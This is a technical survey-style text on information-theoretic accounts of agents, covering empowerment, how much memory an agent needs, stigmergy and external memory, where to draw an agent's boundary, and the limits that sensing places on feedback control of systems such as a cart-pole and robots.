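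The history in this experiment was the last action and the current reading, which together have an entropy of 3.86 bits. The summaries kept 1.95 bits in one version and 1.99 in the other, and both gave the full 0.69 bits of empowerment, so about half the history was redundant. Most of the redundant half was the last action, which the algorithm learned to ignore without being programmed to.

The current reading alone has an entropy of about 2.1 bits, and its nine values don't fit into six states, so the algorithm also had to combine some readings. It grouped rare ones, such as certain corners, with more common ones. This can lose very little information. For example, an agent in the south-west corner and an agent beside the north wall can never get the same reading after one step, so if both situations share a state, the next reading shows which one the agent was in.

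Capdepuy repeated the calculation for many values of $\lambda$ to see how much control each amount of memory allows. The gain in control rose almost linearly from zero to 0.44 bits at about 2 bits of captured history, or roughly 0.22 bits of control per bit of memory. The slope must then fall, because knowing the exact cell takes about 4 more bits of memory, 6 in total, and adds only 0.2 bits of control, about a quarter of the earlier rate.

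The calculation also leaves out the extra memory an automaton needs. The bottleneck method sorts the history again at every step, so the agent must keep that history. An automaton keeps only its previous state. In the 16 cells at the centre of the room, no single step leads to a wall, so the agent has no control over its next reading and the method would put all 16 cells in one state. But an automaton that did this could not tell when the agent was about to come within a step of a wall. It has to distinguish between these cells because the difference matters at later steps, even though it doesn't affect the agent's control over its next reading.

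### Memory for forecasting and memory for energy

Other researchers value memory for how well it forecasts. In an ε-machine, a model from the physics of complex systems, two histories share a state if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that comes next. Capdepuy points out that a context can be smaller, because it leaves out whatever doesn't affect the agent's own loop. If the walls of the room blinked every third step, an agent would have to count to three to forecast its readings, but the count would give it no extra control.

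Information can also be useful for control but not for forecasting, if the forecast leaves out the agent's action. In the exclusive-or world with random actions, knowing the coin doesn't help to forecast the next reading, yet it gives the agent a full bit of control. A memory that forecasts the next reading separately for each possible action can't miss such information, because those forecasts are the channel from which empowerment is calculated.

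Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, value memory by the energy it lets an agent extract from its surroundings. A physical system whose state is known can do work as it becomes random, as a gas does when it expands from one half of a box into the whole. An agent that receives readings it can predict and sends out actions it can't can therefore gain energy, on average at most

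$$W=H(A_t\mid M_t)-H(S_t\mid M_t)$$

per step, where $M_t$ is its memory. The unit is $k_BT\ln 2$, about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. This is far below what a robot dog uses, though Fiderer and colleagues cite ribosomes, the protein factories of living cells, as working within a factor of ten of a related limit.

If actions have no effect on later readings, the formula leads to two compatible rules: the agent should predict the readings as well as possible, and it should choose actions at random without keeping a record of them. In one of the paper's examples, a 1 in the series is always followed by a 0, and a 0 is equally likely to be followed by a 0 or a 1. Remembering the last reading raises the energy gain from 0.08 to 0.33 units per step. This memory doesn't help with control, because the agent cannot affect the series.

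When actions do have effects, the rules conflict, because the agent may have to remember its actions to predict its readings. Fiderer and colleagues prove this with an environment that works like the bather's tap whose boiler lights half the time, where only one of the two actions has a dependable result. An agent that remembers which action it took has $H(A_t\mid M_t)=0$, so it cannot gain energy. A memoryless agent that takes the dependable action 71% of the time gains 0.27 units per step. In a second environment, where actions partly influence the readings, the best agents found by numerical search kept some information about the past, but less than they would have needed to forecast well.

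A context automaton needs a record of the agent's actions, which these agents do well to forget. The coin, the book and the agent's place in the room all show up in how sensor readings depend on actions, so an automaton without that record can easily miss them.

de Cheveigné (2025), in *Graceful forgetting*, rejects the idea of fitting memory to one purpose. He describes human memory as a set of statistics that the brain keeps summarising to make room for new ones, and argues that the summaries should be useful for a wide range of future needs. As in a context automaton, each new memory has to come from the old memory and the latest input, which limits what one can keep. An average, for instance, can't be updated unless one also stores how many values went into it. In his view, limited storage is the only serious reason to throw away the original record.

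This shows a weakness in using present control to decide what to remember. If the dog later learned to bark, facts that its automaton had ignored, such as whether anyone was in the room, might affect what it could do, and it would have no record of them. Calculating empowerment over a longer horizon would include more facts, but still only those relevant to the actions already on the dog's list.

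### What learning agents have to remember

Present-day agents usually learn what to remember while they learn how to act. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a neural network condenses the history into a list of numbers and training adjusts the network so that the agent earns more reward. A simpler option is to keep only the last few readings, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, and so does the difficulty of learning what to do after each.

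Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, propose a fading average instead. If $y_t$ is the latest reading, written as a list of numbers, the memory is

$$z_t=f z_{t-1}+(1-f)\,y_t,$$

where $f$ is between 0 and 1. They prove that for any fraction $f$, under mild conditions, a finite history can be recovered exactly from this one average. But old differences become tiny. Two histories that agree on the last ten readings have averages at most 0.0014 apart when $f=0.5$, and a learner can hardly use so small a difference. With $f=0.9$ the limit is 0.49. Slow fading helps in their test maze, where a sign at the entrance tells the agent which way to turn at the far end of a corridor. Agents with fading averages coped with considerably longer corridors than agents with windows.

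These are ways to build a memory. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, ask what any successful agent's memory must contain, however it is built. They consider an agent that reaches the same visible situation under two hidden conditions, each of which calls for a different action. Since the agent's choice depends on the hidden condition only through its memory, the memory has to differ too. Their theorem puts a number on this. Suppose the agent always reaches the situation, a wrong choice there costs at least $g$, and the agent's total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under both conditions. Ignoring any discount for delay, it can choose wrongly with probability at most $\varepsilon/g$ under each, so the two distributions of memory states must be at least

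$$1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{g}$$

apart in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a mistake costs 1 point and the agent is within 0.05 of the best, the distance is at least 0.9.

Their experiment, ForkWorld, uses a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent knows whether its goal is at the end of the upper or lower arm, but in some episodes the "up" and "down" actions are swapped without notice. The swap plays the role of the coin in the exclusive-or example and stays fixed for a whole episode. Yamin and colleagues trained each kind of agent eight times.

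| Agent | Share of episodes in which it reached the goal |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 |
| Window of three steps, with actions | 0.88 |
| Recurrent network, positions only | 0.75 |
| Recurrent network, positions and actions | 0.78 |
| No memory, told whether the actions are swapped | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network, told whether the actions are swapped | 0.78 |

An agent without memory could have succeeded half the time by always pressing the same button. It did worse because training pushed it in opposite directions at the fork, and it often failed to choose before time ran out. The recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers from step to step, also fell short. They did no better when given the hidden setting, so the difficulty seems to be in training them rather than in what they could remember.

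Yamin and colleagues also tried to read the hidden setting from each agent's internal state. When the agent first reached the fork, they could not (48% correct), because nothing in the corridor reveals the setting. After the agent had tried an arm and come back, they read the setting correctly 97 to 100% of the time in the agents with memory and 50% of the time in the agent without. They could read it nearly as accurately from the recurrent network that received only positions as from the one that also received its actions, probably because a trained network's state largely determines its actions.

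*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that only have to do well on average. The agent bets on whether an event will follow if it takes a given series of actions. Suppose the event has a 75% chance after one history and a 25% chance after another, and both histories end with the same sensor reading. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way, so across the two it wins half its bets, a third fewer than the three quarters it could have won. If few tests involve such pairs, the agent can treat the two histories as the same and still score well on average. Nayebi stresses that the result depends on the tests, because an agent doesn't have to remember a difference on which it is never tested.

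Empowerment is one such test, in which the list of actions and the sensor determine which differences count. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) shows why the choice of test matters. It proves that an agent that is optimal for a rich set of goals must know how the underlying world behaves, even if the agent can't observe it. But the proof relies on goals that refer to the world's true states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world, just as the agent that can push a box but not see it loses nothing by not remembering where the box is.

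## Moving, and marking the world, in place of memory

An agent with little memory can store some information outside its controller, such as in its position. Klyubin and colleagues found this in 2004, when they evolved controllers to hold as much information as possible at the end of a walk about where the walk began.

The walk takes place in the gradient world of the sensor experiments. The agent has to step north, east, south or west every time, and its simple four-point sensor gives the direction of the strongest neighbouring signal. Two directions tie when the agent stands on a diagonal through the source, and all four tie at the source, so the reading there is random.

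The controller is a table that gives one action and one next memory state for each combination of sensor reading and memory state. Klyubin and colleagues scored each table by the mutual information $I(R_0;M_{t'})$ between the agent's starting cell and its memory state at the end of a run of $t'$ steps. In the shorter runs, the agent took five steps, starting from a random cell in a five-by-five square around the source. Identifying the starting cell therefore takes $\log_2 25\approx 4.64$ bits, and a controller with $|M|$ memory states can store at most $\log_2|M|$ bits.

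One population of controllers followed the gradient, always stepping towards the strongest signal, so evolution could change only how they updated their memory. In the other population, evolution could change the steps as well. After 1,000 generations, these free controllers clearly did better. The best possible free controller must do at least as well as the best gradient-follower, because every gradient-follower is also a possible free controller. But evolution had to find the better ones in a far larger search space. With four memory states, there are $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, free controllers for every gradient-following one.

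### Choosing what to sense

Suppose an agent that follows the gradient starts either one or three cells east of the source. Its first reading is west in both cases. If it starts one cell away, it steps onto the source, where its reading is random, and then onto a random neighbouring cell, where the reading points back to the source. After two steps, its sensor is equally likely to give any of the four directions. If it starts three cells away, it reads west throughout those two steps. A final reading of west could therefore come from either start, and to tell them apart the agent has to remember whether it read anything else on the way.

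A free agent can walk north twice instead. If it started one cell east of the source, the source is now mainly to the south, and the sensor reads south. If it started three cells east, the sensor still reads west. The last reading is enough to tell the two starts apart, so the agent can forget the earlier readings.

Following the gradient also brings the agent to the same place wherever it starts. Any information about its starting position that it has not recorded by the time it reaches the source is lost, because an agent that came from the east is then in the same position as one that came from the north. A free agent can move so that different starting positions lead to different later positions, and sense the difference later.

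Klyubin and colleagues used the information bottleneck method to calculate the most that a memory of a given size could hold for gradient-followers. The calculation works because all gradient-followers that start from the same place get the same readings, apart from random differences. The researchers suggest that the limit may also apply to free controllers, but the calculation doesn't establish this, because a free agent's steps change what it reads.

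People also move things to find out about them. Klyubin and colleagues cite a study of the video game Tetris by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, in which advanced players rotated a falling block before it was fully in view. This let them identify its shape sooner than if they had waited.

### Codes for place and time

To see what the controllers stored, Klyubin and colleagues repeated the experiment for 15 steps with a square of 11 by 11 cells. For each final memory state, they mapped where the agent had probably started. The maps hardly overlapped, so most starting cells each led to one particular state.

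Some of the maps were not compact regions. The best gradient-follower with eight states had a factorial code, in which different parts of the memory state stand for independent features, as the letter and number do in a map reference. One feature was whether the agent had started in the northern or southern half of the grid, and another was the colour its starting cell would have if the grid were a chessboard.

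An agent that follows the gradient can hardly avoid sensing the colour of its starting cell. Every step takes it to a cell of the other colour. It reaches the source within ten steps, even from a corner, and then moves back and forth between the source and the cells next to it. After 15 steps, it is on the source if its starting cell was the opposite colour to the source, and beside the source if the colours matched. Two readings in a row help tell these cases apart, because the reading beside the source always points back the way the agent came, while the reading on the source is random.

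This code depends on time as well as place. A memory state that flips at every step can track the colour of the agent's current cell. Working out the starting colour from that state also requires knowing whether the agent has taken an odd or even number of steps. In the experiment the agent always took 15 steps, so the number was known to be odd.

In their 2007 paper on representations of space and time, Klyubin and colleagues again selected controllers for information flow alone. They call the resulting representations implicit. *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (2011) reports that the group also used measures of synergy to test whether the sensors' information about position splits into independent features. Synergy is information that two variables give together but neither gives alone. In the exclusive-or world, for example, the action and the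 reading reveal the coin only when combined.

Only someone who knows where the agent started can calculate the score in these experiments. Klyubin and colleagues pointed out that this makes the score unsuitable for a robot adapting on its own, and said they were looking for one that an agent could calculate from the information it has. They proposed empowerment the following year.

### Leaving a message and finding it again

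The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word stigmergy in 1959 to explain how termites coordinate their work. It means communication through changes in shared surroundings, such as the scent trails that lead ants to food. A note on the fridge works the same way, even if the writer and the reader are the same person. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, an airliner pilot works out the flap settings for various speeds long before landing and sets markers on the airspeed indicator, so that nobody in the crew has to remember or recalculate the settings on the way down.

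Their own experiment, also from 2004, uses the gradient world again. The agent starts at the source in a random memory state, which serves as the message. After 15 steps the researchers erase its memory by setting it to state 1. After 30 steps they measure how much information the memory state contains about the original message, $I(M_0;M_{30})$. The agent can change nothing in this world except its position, so any part of the message that survives the erasure must be stored in that position.

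Separate evolutionary searches for each memory size from 2 to 13 states found controllers that could do this. A simple four-state scheme shows how it can work and what makes it hard. States 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for north, east, south and west, and the agent walks in the direction of its message. When its memory is erased, the agent is 15 cells from the source, and its sensor points back towards the source. A reading of south means the agent is north of the source, so the message was 1. The other three readings identify the other messages in the same way.

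The agent has to use the same table for writing and for reading, which causes errors. An agent whose message is 1 starts in state 1 at the source, where the sensor points in a random direction. The agent uses the table as if it had taken this reading after the erasure, and three times in four it switches to another message. The other messages get through intact, so the scheme carries about 1.32 of the 2 bits.

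Klyubin and colleagues say the information is stored in the relation between the agent and its environment, since the environment itself never changes. They compare this to choosing which of several rooms to sleep in as a reminder of what to do the next day.

In a second experiment, a sender has to leave a message for a different agent by pushing a box. Unlike the unseen box in the 2005 grid, this one gives off the same signal as the source, so its position affects the gradient. After 15 steps, the researchers replace the sender with a receiver, which starts at the source with its memory in state 1 and also has 15 steps. The sender and receiver controllers evolved in pairs, with 2 to 11 memory states.

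At most 1 bit got through when the sender started from a random cell in an 11-by-11 square, and more got through when it always started at the source. A likely reason is that a sender in a corner needs up to ten steps to reach the centre, and the side it arrives from depends on where it started as well as on the message. Nearly all the controllers used the same code, in which they either left the box at the centre or pushed it straight north, east, south or west. If only these five outcomes count, the code can carry at most $\log_2 5\approx 2.32$ bits.

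Some receivers also picked up information about where the sender had started, although evolution had not selected for this. Klyubin and colleagues compare this information to the traces that any activity leaves for others to exploit, and expect that such traces could lead to a race between hiding them and finding them.

### Trails for learning agents

In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) study whether agents that learn by trial and error also use their surroundings as memory. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other observation earlier. In their example, a reader unfolds the corner of a page whenever she reads and folds it when she stops, so a folded corner means she has been there before. They prove that at least one observation can be removed from a history containing an artifact without losing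 any information about what the agent will observe next.

The definition of an artifact doesn't require anyone to make a mark. If a room has only one door, the view inside the room is an artifact of the view of the door. An agent's position can therefore record its past, as it did for the agent whose memory was erased.

In the experiments, agents learn to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Each cell shows a faint pattern of noise, and the agent sees its own cell and the eight around it as a 24-by-24-pixel image. Martin and colleagues measure an agent's memory by its number of weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. If a smaller agent with a visible path does at least as well as a larger one without a path, they conclude that the smaller agent has moved some of its memory into the environment.

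A linear agent with 16 weights per action and the shortest path drawn on the floor earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues therefore estimated the external memory at no more than 48 weights per action. Without a path, linear agents needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal.

Much of this may not be memory. The researchers drew the path, so the agent got information about a route it had never taken, as it would from a signpost. Linear agents also benefited from random paths, a path that veered away from the goal, and a set of geometric landmarks. Martin and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents do more than follow paths. But a landmark helps an agent work out where it is, whether or not it has been there before.

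Linear agents with fewer weights have less memory and also see less of the image. An agent with 16 weights per action sees only the central 4 by 4 pixels. The paper's neural-network agents all see the whole image, and they too did better with the shortest path.

The experiment in which the agent leaves a gradually fading trail is a closer parallel to stigmergy. The agent got no reward for leaving or following the trail. Total reward tended to be higher with the trail, but the test for external memory succeeded only for linear agents with 256 weights per action. The result at 400 weights missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The neural networks, which learn from a store of old experiences, could not learn a good policy while the trail kept changing.

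### One bit in a notebook

If a trail can serve as memory, it is no longer obvious where the agent ends. Philosophers have argued about this at least since 1998, when Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that parts of a person's surroundings can belong to the person's mind. The calculated value of an agent's empowerment depends on where we draw this boundary.

Suppose an agent has a notebook with room for one mark. One of its two actions leaves the page marked, the other leaves it blank, and nothing else the agent senses ever changes. If the notebook is part of the surroundings and the sensor reads the page, the two actions lead to different readings, so the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If the notebook is part of the agent's memory, the actions change $M$ but not the sensor reading, so the agent has no empowerment.

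A longer horizon makes no difference, because what the agent stores in memory can affect later sensor readings only by changing its actions, and the empowerment calculation removes the influence of memory on action.

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the agent has no memory and the channel ends at the sensor, so the question doesn't arise. The missing bit comes back if the channel also includes the agent's later memory, as Klyubin and colleagues allow in their other 2005 paper:

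| Where the notebook belongs | What the channel ends at | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Next sensor reading | 1 bit |
| Memory | Next sensor reading | 0 bits |
| Memory | Next sensor reading and next memory state | 1 bit |

The last row also holds only if the model has an arrow from the action to the next memory state, as in Capdepuy's version. The 2004 controllers choose an action and the next memory state at the same time, so the action doesn't cause the change in memory, and writing would again contribute nothing.

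Including memory can overstate what an agent controls. Suppose an agent has a hundred actions that all produce the same sensor reading, and it keeps a record of its last action. If the channel includes that record, the agent's empowerment rises from zero to $\log_2 100\approx 6.64$ bits, although it affects nothing outside itself. Counting memory therefore seems reasonable only for information that arrived through the sensor, and under that rule this agent's empowerment is zero again.

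The boundary between agent and world affects only the credit for writing a note, not the note's value as context. If the page shows which face of the hidden coin is up, the agent in the exclusive-or world gains 1 bit, whether it learns the face from its sensor or from its memory.

### Where to draw the line

Klyubin and colleagues call the environment a by-product of the interplay between an agent's sensors and actuators. On this view, listing the sensors and actuators also sets the boundary between agent and environment. A robot's parts list supplies them, but the list is less clear for an animal, whose body takes in matter, gives it off and moves about. Polani, Biehl and Ikegami (2016), in *Towards information based space-time patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, argue that any way of representing agents has to allow for metabolism, movement and the possibility that things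 could have gone differently.

The standard loop treats the agent as a fixed set of variables. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, drop this assumption to cover entities like the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple rule. The glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid, so no fixed set of cells makes it up. They describe such an entity by the values of particular cells at particular times, and then have to define what it would mean for the entity to act or perceive.

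An entity acts at time $t$ if a different entity could have occupied the same cells at that moment, in the same surroundings, and looked different one step later. It would then be impossible to predict from the surroundings at time $t$ alone which of the two would follow. Perception is defined by how the present surroundings affect what comes next, across all the entities that share the same past. Two states of the surroundings are the same perception if they give every possible next stage the same probability.

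When the entity is a memory that always occupies the same variables, these definitions give back the ordinary loop. The perceptions become sensor readings, with two states of the environment $E_t$ giving the same reading if they have the same effect on the next memory state. The entity can act exactly when

$$H(M_{t+1}\mid E_t)>0,$$

that is, when the environment does not completely determine the agent's next state. In the ordinary loop the agent can change only the values of its variables. Biehl and Polani's entities can also change which variables they occupy, so in principle an agent could take in a notebook when it picks one up and lose it again when it puts it down.

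Biehl and Polani leave the choice of which patterns count as entities to a separate criterion. They concede that their definition of action would include purely random events, and they rely on that choice, or on a future definition of goals, to rule these out.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame of reference, made up of four choices: where to draw the system's boundary, which variables could be the causes of its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. In an example the paper borrows from Niels Bohr, a stick in a person's hand can be part of what acts and senses, or just another object, depending on what the person is doing. One can likewise draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few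 layers. The paper cites a proof by Nan Jiang that the program's optimal policy can depend on this choice.

They describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't define a frame mathematically or give a rule for choosing one, though they suggest choosing frames that predict or explain behaviour well.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes looking instead at how a system processes information from outside. But this relies on a sensory mechanism linking the environment to the system's internal states, so it already requires a boundary between the system and its environment.

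A quantity can depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and people who know which frame is meant can agree on both. Empowerment depends on the agent's boundary in a similar way, since everyone who puts the notebook outside the agent will calculate 1 bit. But physics has a rule for converting speeds from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency. Without one, it is hard to tell when two observers who draw the boundary differently are describing the same agent.

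## Balancing a pole: acting blind and acting with feedback

In most of the experiments so far, researchers calculated an agent's empowerment without letting the agent act on it. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues used empowerment to choose the actions of a simulated cart that carries a hinged pole along a straight track. Engineers have long used this system to test controllers, normally with the goal of keeping the pole upright. Here, the controller's only goal was to move, at every step, to the state with the most empowerment.

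The cart weighs 1 kilogram. The pole is 1 metre long, weighs 100 grams, and stays down once it falls flat. At each step the agent pushes the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. After ten pushes it reads the pole's angle, which the sensor sorts into 101 equal bins between flat on one side and flat on the other. The 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes could carry 10 bits, but 101 readings can carry at most 6.66.

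The sensor's limited precision matters because if the sensor reported the angle exactly, almost every action sequence would produce a different reading, and almost every state would have the same, maximal empowerment. Jung and colleagues later extended the experiment to continuous states and had the agent learn how the system moves. They avoided this problem by adding a little random noise.

Klyubin and colleagues first varied the starting angle of a motionless pole. Empowerment is highest when the pole is vertical and decreases, with small irregularities, as the pole leans further, until it drops abruptly to zero at a critical angle. Beyond that angle, the pole lies flat by the final reading whatever the agent does. According to the model's equations, a steady push can raise a motionless pole that leans less than about 43 degrees, so the critical angle must be at least that large.

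When Klyubin and colleagues also varied the pole's starting speed, the vertical pole was no longer quite the best. Some states in which the pole leans but is swinging quickly back towards the vertical have 0.07 bits more. An experimenter can place the system in such a state, but the agent can't bring it there with its own pushes in a sustained run. They compare these states to a Garden of Eden, the name mathematicians give to a state with no predecessor. The effect disappears if there is no cart and the agent twists the pole at its base instead.

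The controller predicts the state each of its two possible pushes would lead to, compares the ten-step empowerment of those states, and makes the push that leads to the state with higher empowerment. This balanced the pole, although the calculation extends only eleven steps ahead.

The result depends partly on the choice of sensor. Once the pole has fallen, the agent has no empowerment because it senses only the pole's angle. The cart still responds to every push, so an agent that sensed the cart's position instead would keep plenty of empowerment and have much less reason to balance the pole.

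### What blind planning misses

The controller uses the pole's current angle and speed to choose each push. However, the empowerment values it compares are open-loop, calculated for ten pushes chosen "blindly", as Klyubin and colleagues put it. The controller never carries out such a sequence, because after each push it reads the angle and speed again and repeats the comparison.

Assuming that the agent is blind makes little difference in this simulation. The cart and pole move deterministically, so an agent that knew its exact starting state could predict every later sensor reading and would gain nothing by looking. The only uncertainty comes from how the researchers calculated each value, which was from 625 slightly different starting states because small differences can grow. If gusts of wind hit the pole, an agent that could see and correct the effect of each gust would have much more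 control than a blind one.

An example with one lamp and two actions shows the extreme case. The agent first tries to set the lamp to on or off, but a hidden coin, tossed after the agent acts, determines whether the lamp ends up in the chosen state or the opposite one. The agent sees the result, then either leaves the lamp alone or toggles it, which always works, and observes the lamp again.

If the agent fixes both actions in advance, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off, whichever actions it chooses. Its open-loop empowerment, which counts only the final reading, is therefore 0 bits. If the agent looks before its second action, it can toggle the lamp whenever the coin has left the lamp in the wrong state. It can then bring about either final reading, so its closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

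A closed-loop agent chooses between plans that specify the second action for each thing it might see after the first. "End with the lamp on" and "end with the lamp off" are two such plans, and the final reading shows which one the agent followed. If the agent misread the lamp one time in four before its second action, the final reading would give only 0.19 bits of information about the plan instead of 1 bit, as with the faulty tap.

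This is feedback, not context, because the agent doesn't have the information when it starts. Nobody has tossed the coin at that point, and the lamp the agent sees halfway through is a result of its first action. After the first action, the same observation becomes context for the second action considered alone. The cart's controller gets its feedback this way, since each new look at the pole provides the context for the next comparison.

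Closed-loop empowerment is much harder to calculate directly, because feedback greatly increases the number of possible plans. A cart that makes only two pushes has four blind sequences, but if it senses one of 101 angles between the pushes, it has $2^{102}$ plans, about $5\times10^{30}$.

### Information with a direction

Feedback also makes ordinary mutual information misleading as a measure of control. For open-loop agents, cutting the arrows that lead into the actions and choosing the actions at random removed the misleading correlations. But one of those arrows runs from the sensor to the next action, so cutting it would remove the feedback.

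Suppose the agent makes sure the lamp ends up on by toggling it exactly when the first reading is "off". The mutual information between its actions and its readings is then 1 bit, because its second action matches its first reading perfectly. But this bit reflects the lamp's effect on the agent. The final reading is always "on", so it carries no information.

In 1990, James Massey introduced a quantity that counts only one direction. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, trace its origin to Hans Marko's theory of two-way communication from 1973. For actions $A_1,\dots,A_n$ and the readings $S_1,\dots,S_n$ that follow them, the directed information is

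$$I(A_{1:n}\to S_{1:n})=\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\,S_i\mid S_{1:i-1}).$$

Each term is the information that the actions up to step $i$ give about the reading at step $i$, beyond what the earlier readings already give. Ordinary mutual information is the same sum with all $n$ actions in every term. It therefore includes actions that come after a reading and may be responses to it. A conservation law that Massey and Massey proved in 2005 shows exactly how much this adds:

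$$I(A_{1:n};S_{1:n})=I(A_{1:n}\to S_{1:n})+\sum_{i=2}^{n} I(S_{1:i-1};\,A_i\mid A_{1:i-1}).$$

The last sum measures the information flowing from readings to later actions. For the agent whose goal is always to have the lamp on, the first part is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit. For an open-loop agent, the second part is always zero, so directed and ordinary information are equal.

Capdepuy used directed information to include feedback in the model of the perception-action loop, and defined empowerment as the most directed information from actions to readings that any closed-loop agent could achieve. Capdepuy's sum counts every reading, while the 2008 measure of Klyubin and colleagues counts only the last. The two can therefore differ even when only open-loop agents are allowed, although Abel and colleagues state that the formula then gives back the 2008 measure. In the lamp example, a blind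 agent that decides at random whether to toggle sends 1 bit by Capdepuy's measure, because the two readings together show whether it toggled. It sends 0 bits by the 2008 measure, because it can't choose whether the lamp ends up on.

### What a bit of sensing is worth

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on how much feedback can help a controller make a system less variable. They describe feedback control as "essentially a zero sum game", in which each bit the controller gathers about the system allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

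Let $X$ be the state of the system at the start, $C$ the controller's choice of action and $X'$ the state afterwards. The theorem is

$$H(X)-H(X')\;\le\;\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}+I(X;C),$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is the largest reduction in entropy that any single action, chosen without looking, can achieve from any starting distribution. The longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, has a short proof:

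1. A controller that has looked and settled on action $c$ is in the same position as a blind controller that faces a smaller uncertainty, $H(X\mid c)$. Its action can remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ of this, so $H(X'\mid c)\ge H(X\mid c)-\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$.
2. The same inequality holds on average over the actions: $H(X'\mid C)\ge H(X\mid C)-\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$.
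3. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the result, so $H(X')\ge H(X'\mid C)$.
4. Therefore $H(X)-H(X')\le H(X)-H(X\mid C)+\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$, and the difference $H(X)-H(X\mid C)$ is $I(X;C)$.

The lamp after the coin toss reaches this limit. It is equally likely to be on or off, and neither toggling it nor leaving it alone makes it more predictable. A controller that sees the lamp gathers 1 bit and can remove the full bit of uncertainty by toggling the lamp only when it is off.

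A controller can also gather information that doesn't improve its control. If the lamp is already on nine times in ten and the sensor errs one time in ten, a controller that toggles the lamp whenever the sensor reports "off" gathers 0.21 bits but still leaves the lamp off one time in ten, as often as if it had done nothing.

The words "from any starting distribution" are essential. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of four boxes. One action moves whatever is in boxes 1 and 2 into box 1 and leaves boxes 3 and 4 alone. The other moves whatever is in boxes 3 and 4 into box 1, and moves the contents of boxes 1 and 2 into boxes 3 and 4. Used blindly, either action lowers the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.5. But a controller that knows which pair of boxes holds the object can always get it into box 1, so one bit of information improves the result by 1.5 bits. This is consistent with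 the theorem, because each action removes one bit when the object is certain to be in the pair that the action moves into box 1. $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is therefore 1 bit, and the theorem's limit is 2 bits.

The theorem gives the minimum information a controller must sense to control a chaotic system. Touchette and Lloyd consider a system in which every available action stretches the range of possible states by a factor of at least $2^{\lambda}$ per step. A blind controller cannot stop this range from growing. To stop it, a controller must gather at least $\lambda$ bits about the state at every step, which is 1 bit if the range doubles.

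Over several steps, a measurement helps the controller only if it provides new information. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) shows that a series of measurements can reduce entropy by no more than the same number of independent measurements, because correlated measurements contain some of the same information.

### Limits on what a sensor lets a robot do

A system can have low entropy without doing what we want. A lamp that is always off, for example, has no entropy but is no use to someone who wants to read. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* mentions that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the theorem to a wider class of cost functions, and roboticists have since derived limits on how well a robot can do a particular task.

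Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, bound the reward that any controller could earn with a given sensor, however large its neural network and however long its training. For a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1, the limit depends on two numbers. One is $q$, the best average reward a robot could get without looking. The other is $I$, the information its sensor gives about the state of the world. The best achievable reward is at most the largest $p$ for which

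$$p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\; I.$$

If a robot has to guess whether a lamp is on, and the lamp is on half the time, then $q=0.5$. A sensor that is wrong one time in four provides 0.19 bits, for which the formula gives a limit of 0.75. The robot reaches this limit by guessing whatever its sensor reports. In a task where a blind robot scores 0.9, the formula would allow a perfect score with the same 0.19 bits.

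For tasks with several steps, Majumdar and colleagues apply the bound backwards from the last decision. In one example, a robot must reach a goal without falling into lava. It doesn't know where it starts, but the sequence left, right, right takes it to the goal from every safe starting place. This blind plan earns 3.425 points on average, and the calculated limit for a sensor that gives no information is 3.5. In another example, a robot must catch a falling ball that may drift either way, so it has no good blind plan and depends much more on its sensor.

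The third example compares two depth sensors on a robot that must choose one of ten paths past six randomly placed obstacles. With a sensor that measures distance along only 5 rays, no controller can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time (this limit holds with 95% confidence). A neural network with a 50-ray sensor avoided collisions about 86% of the time, which better software alone could not achieve with the 5-ray sensor.

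These limits become loose when feedback works well. The multi-step calculation bases the sensor's information on the states the robot would pass through if it acted blindly. A good controller keeps the robot in a small range of states, where the sensor has less to distinguish, so the calculation overestimates how much information the controller can receive.

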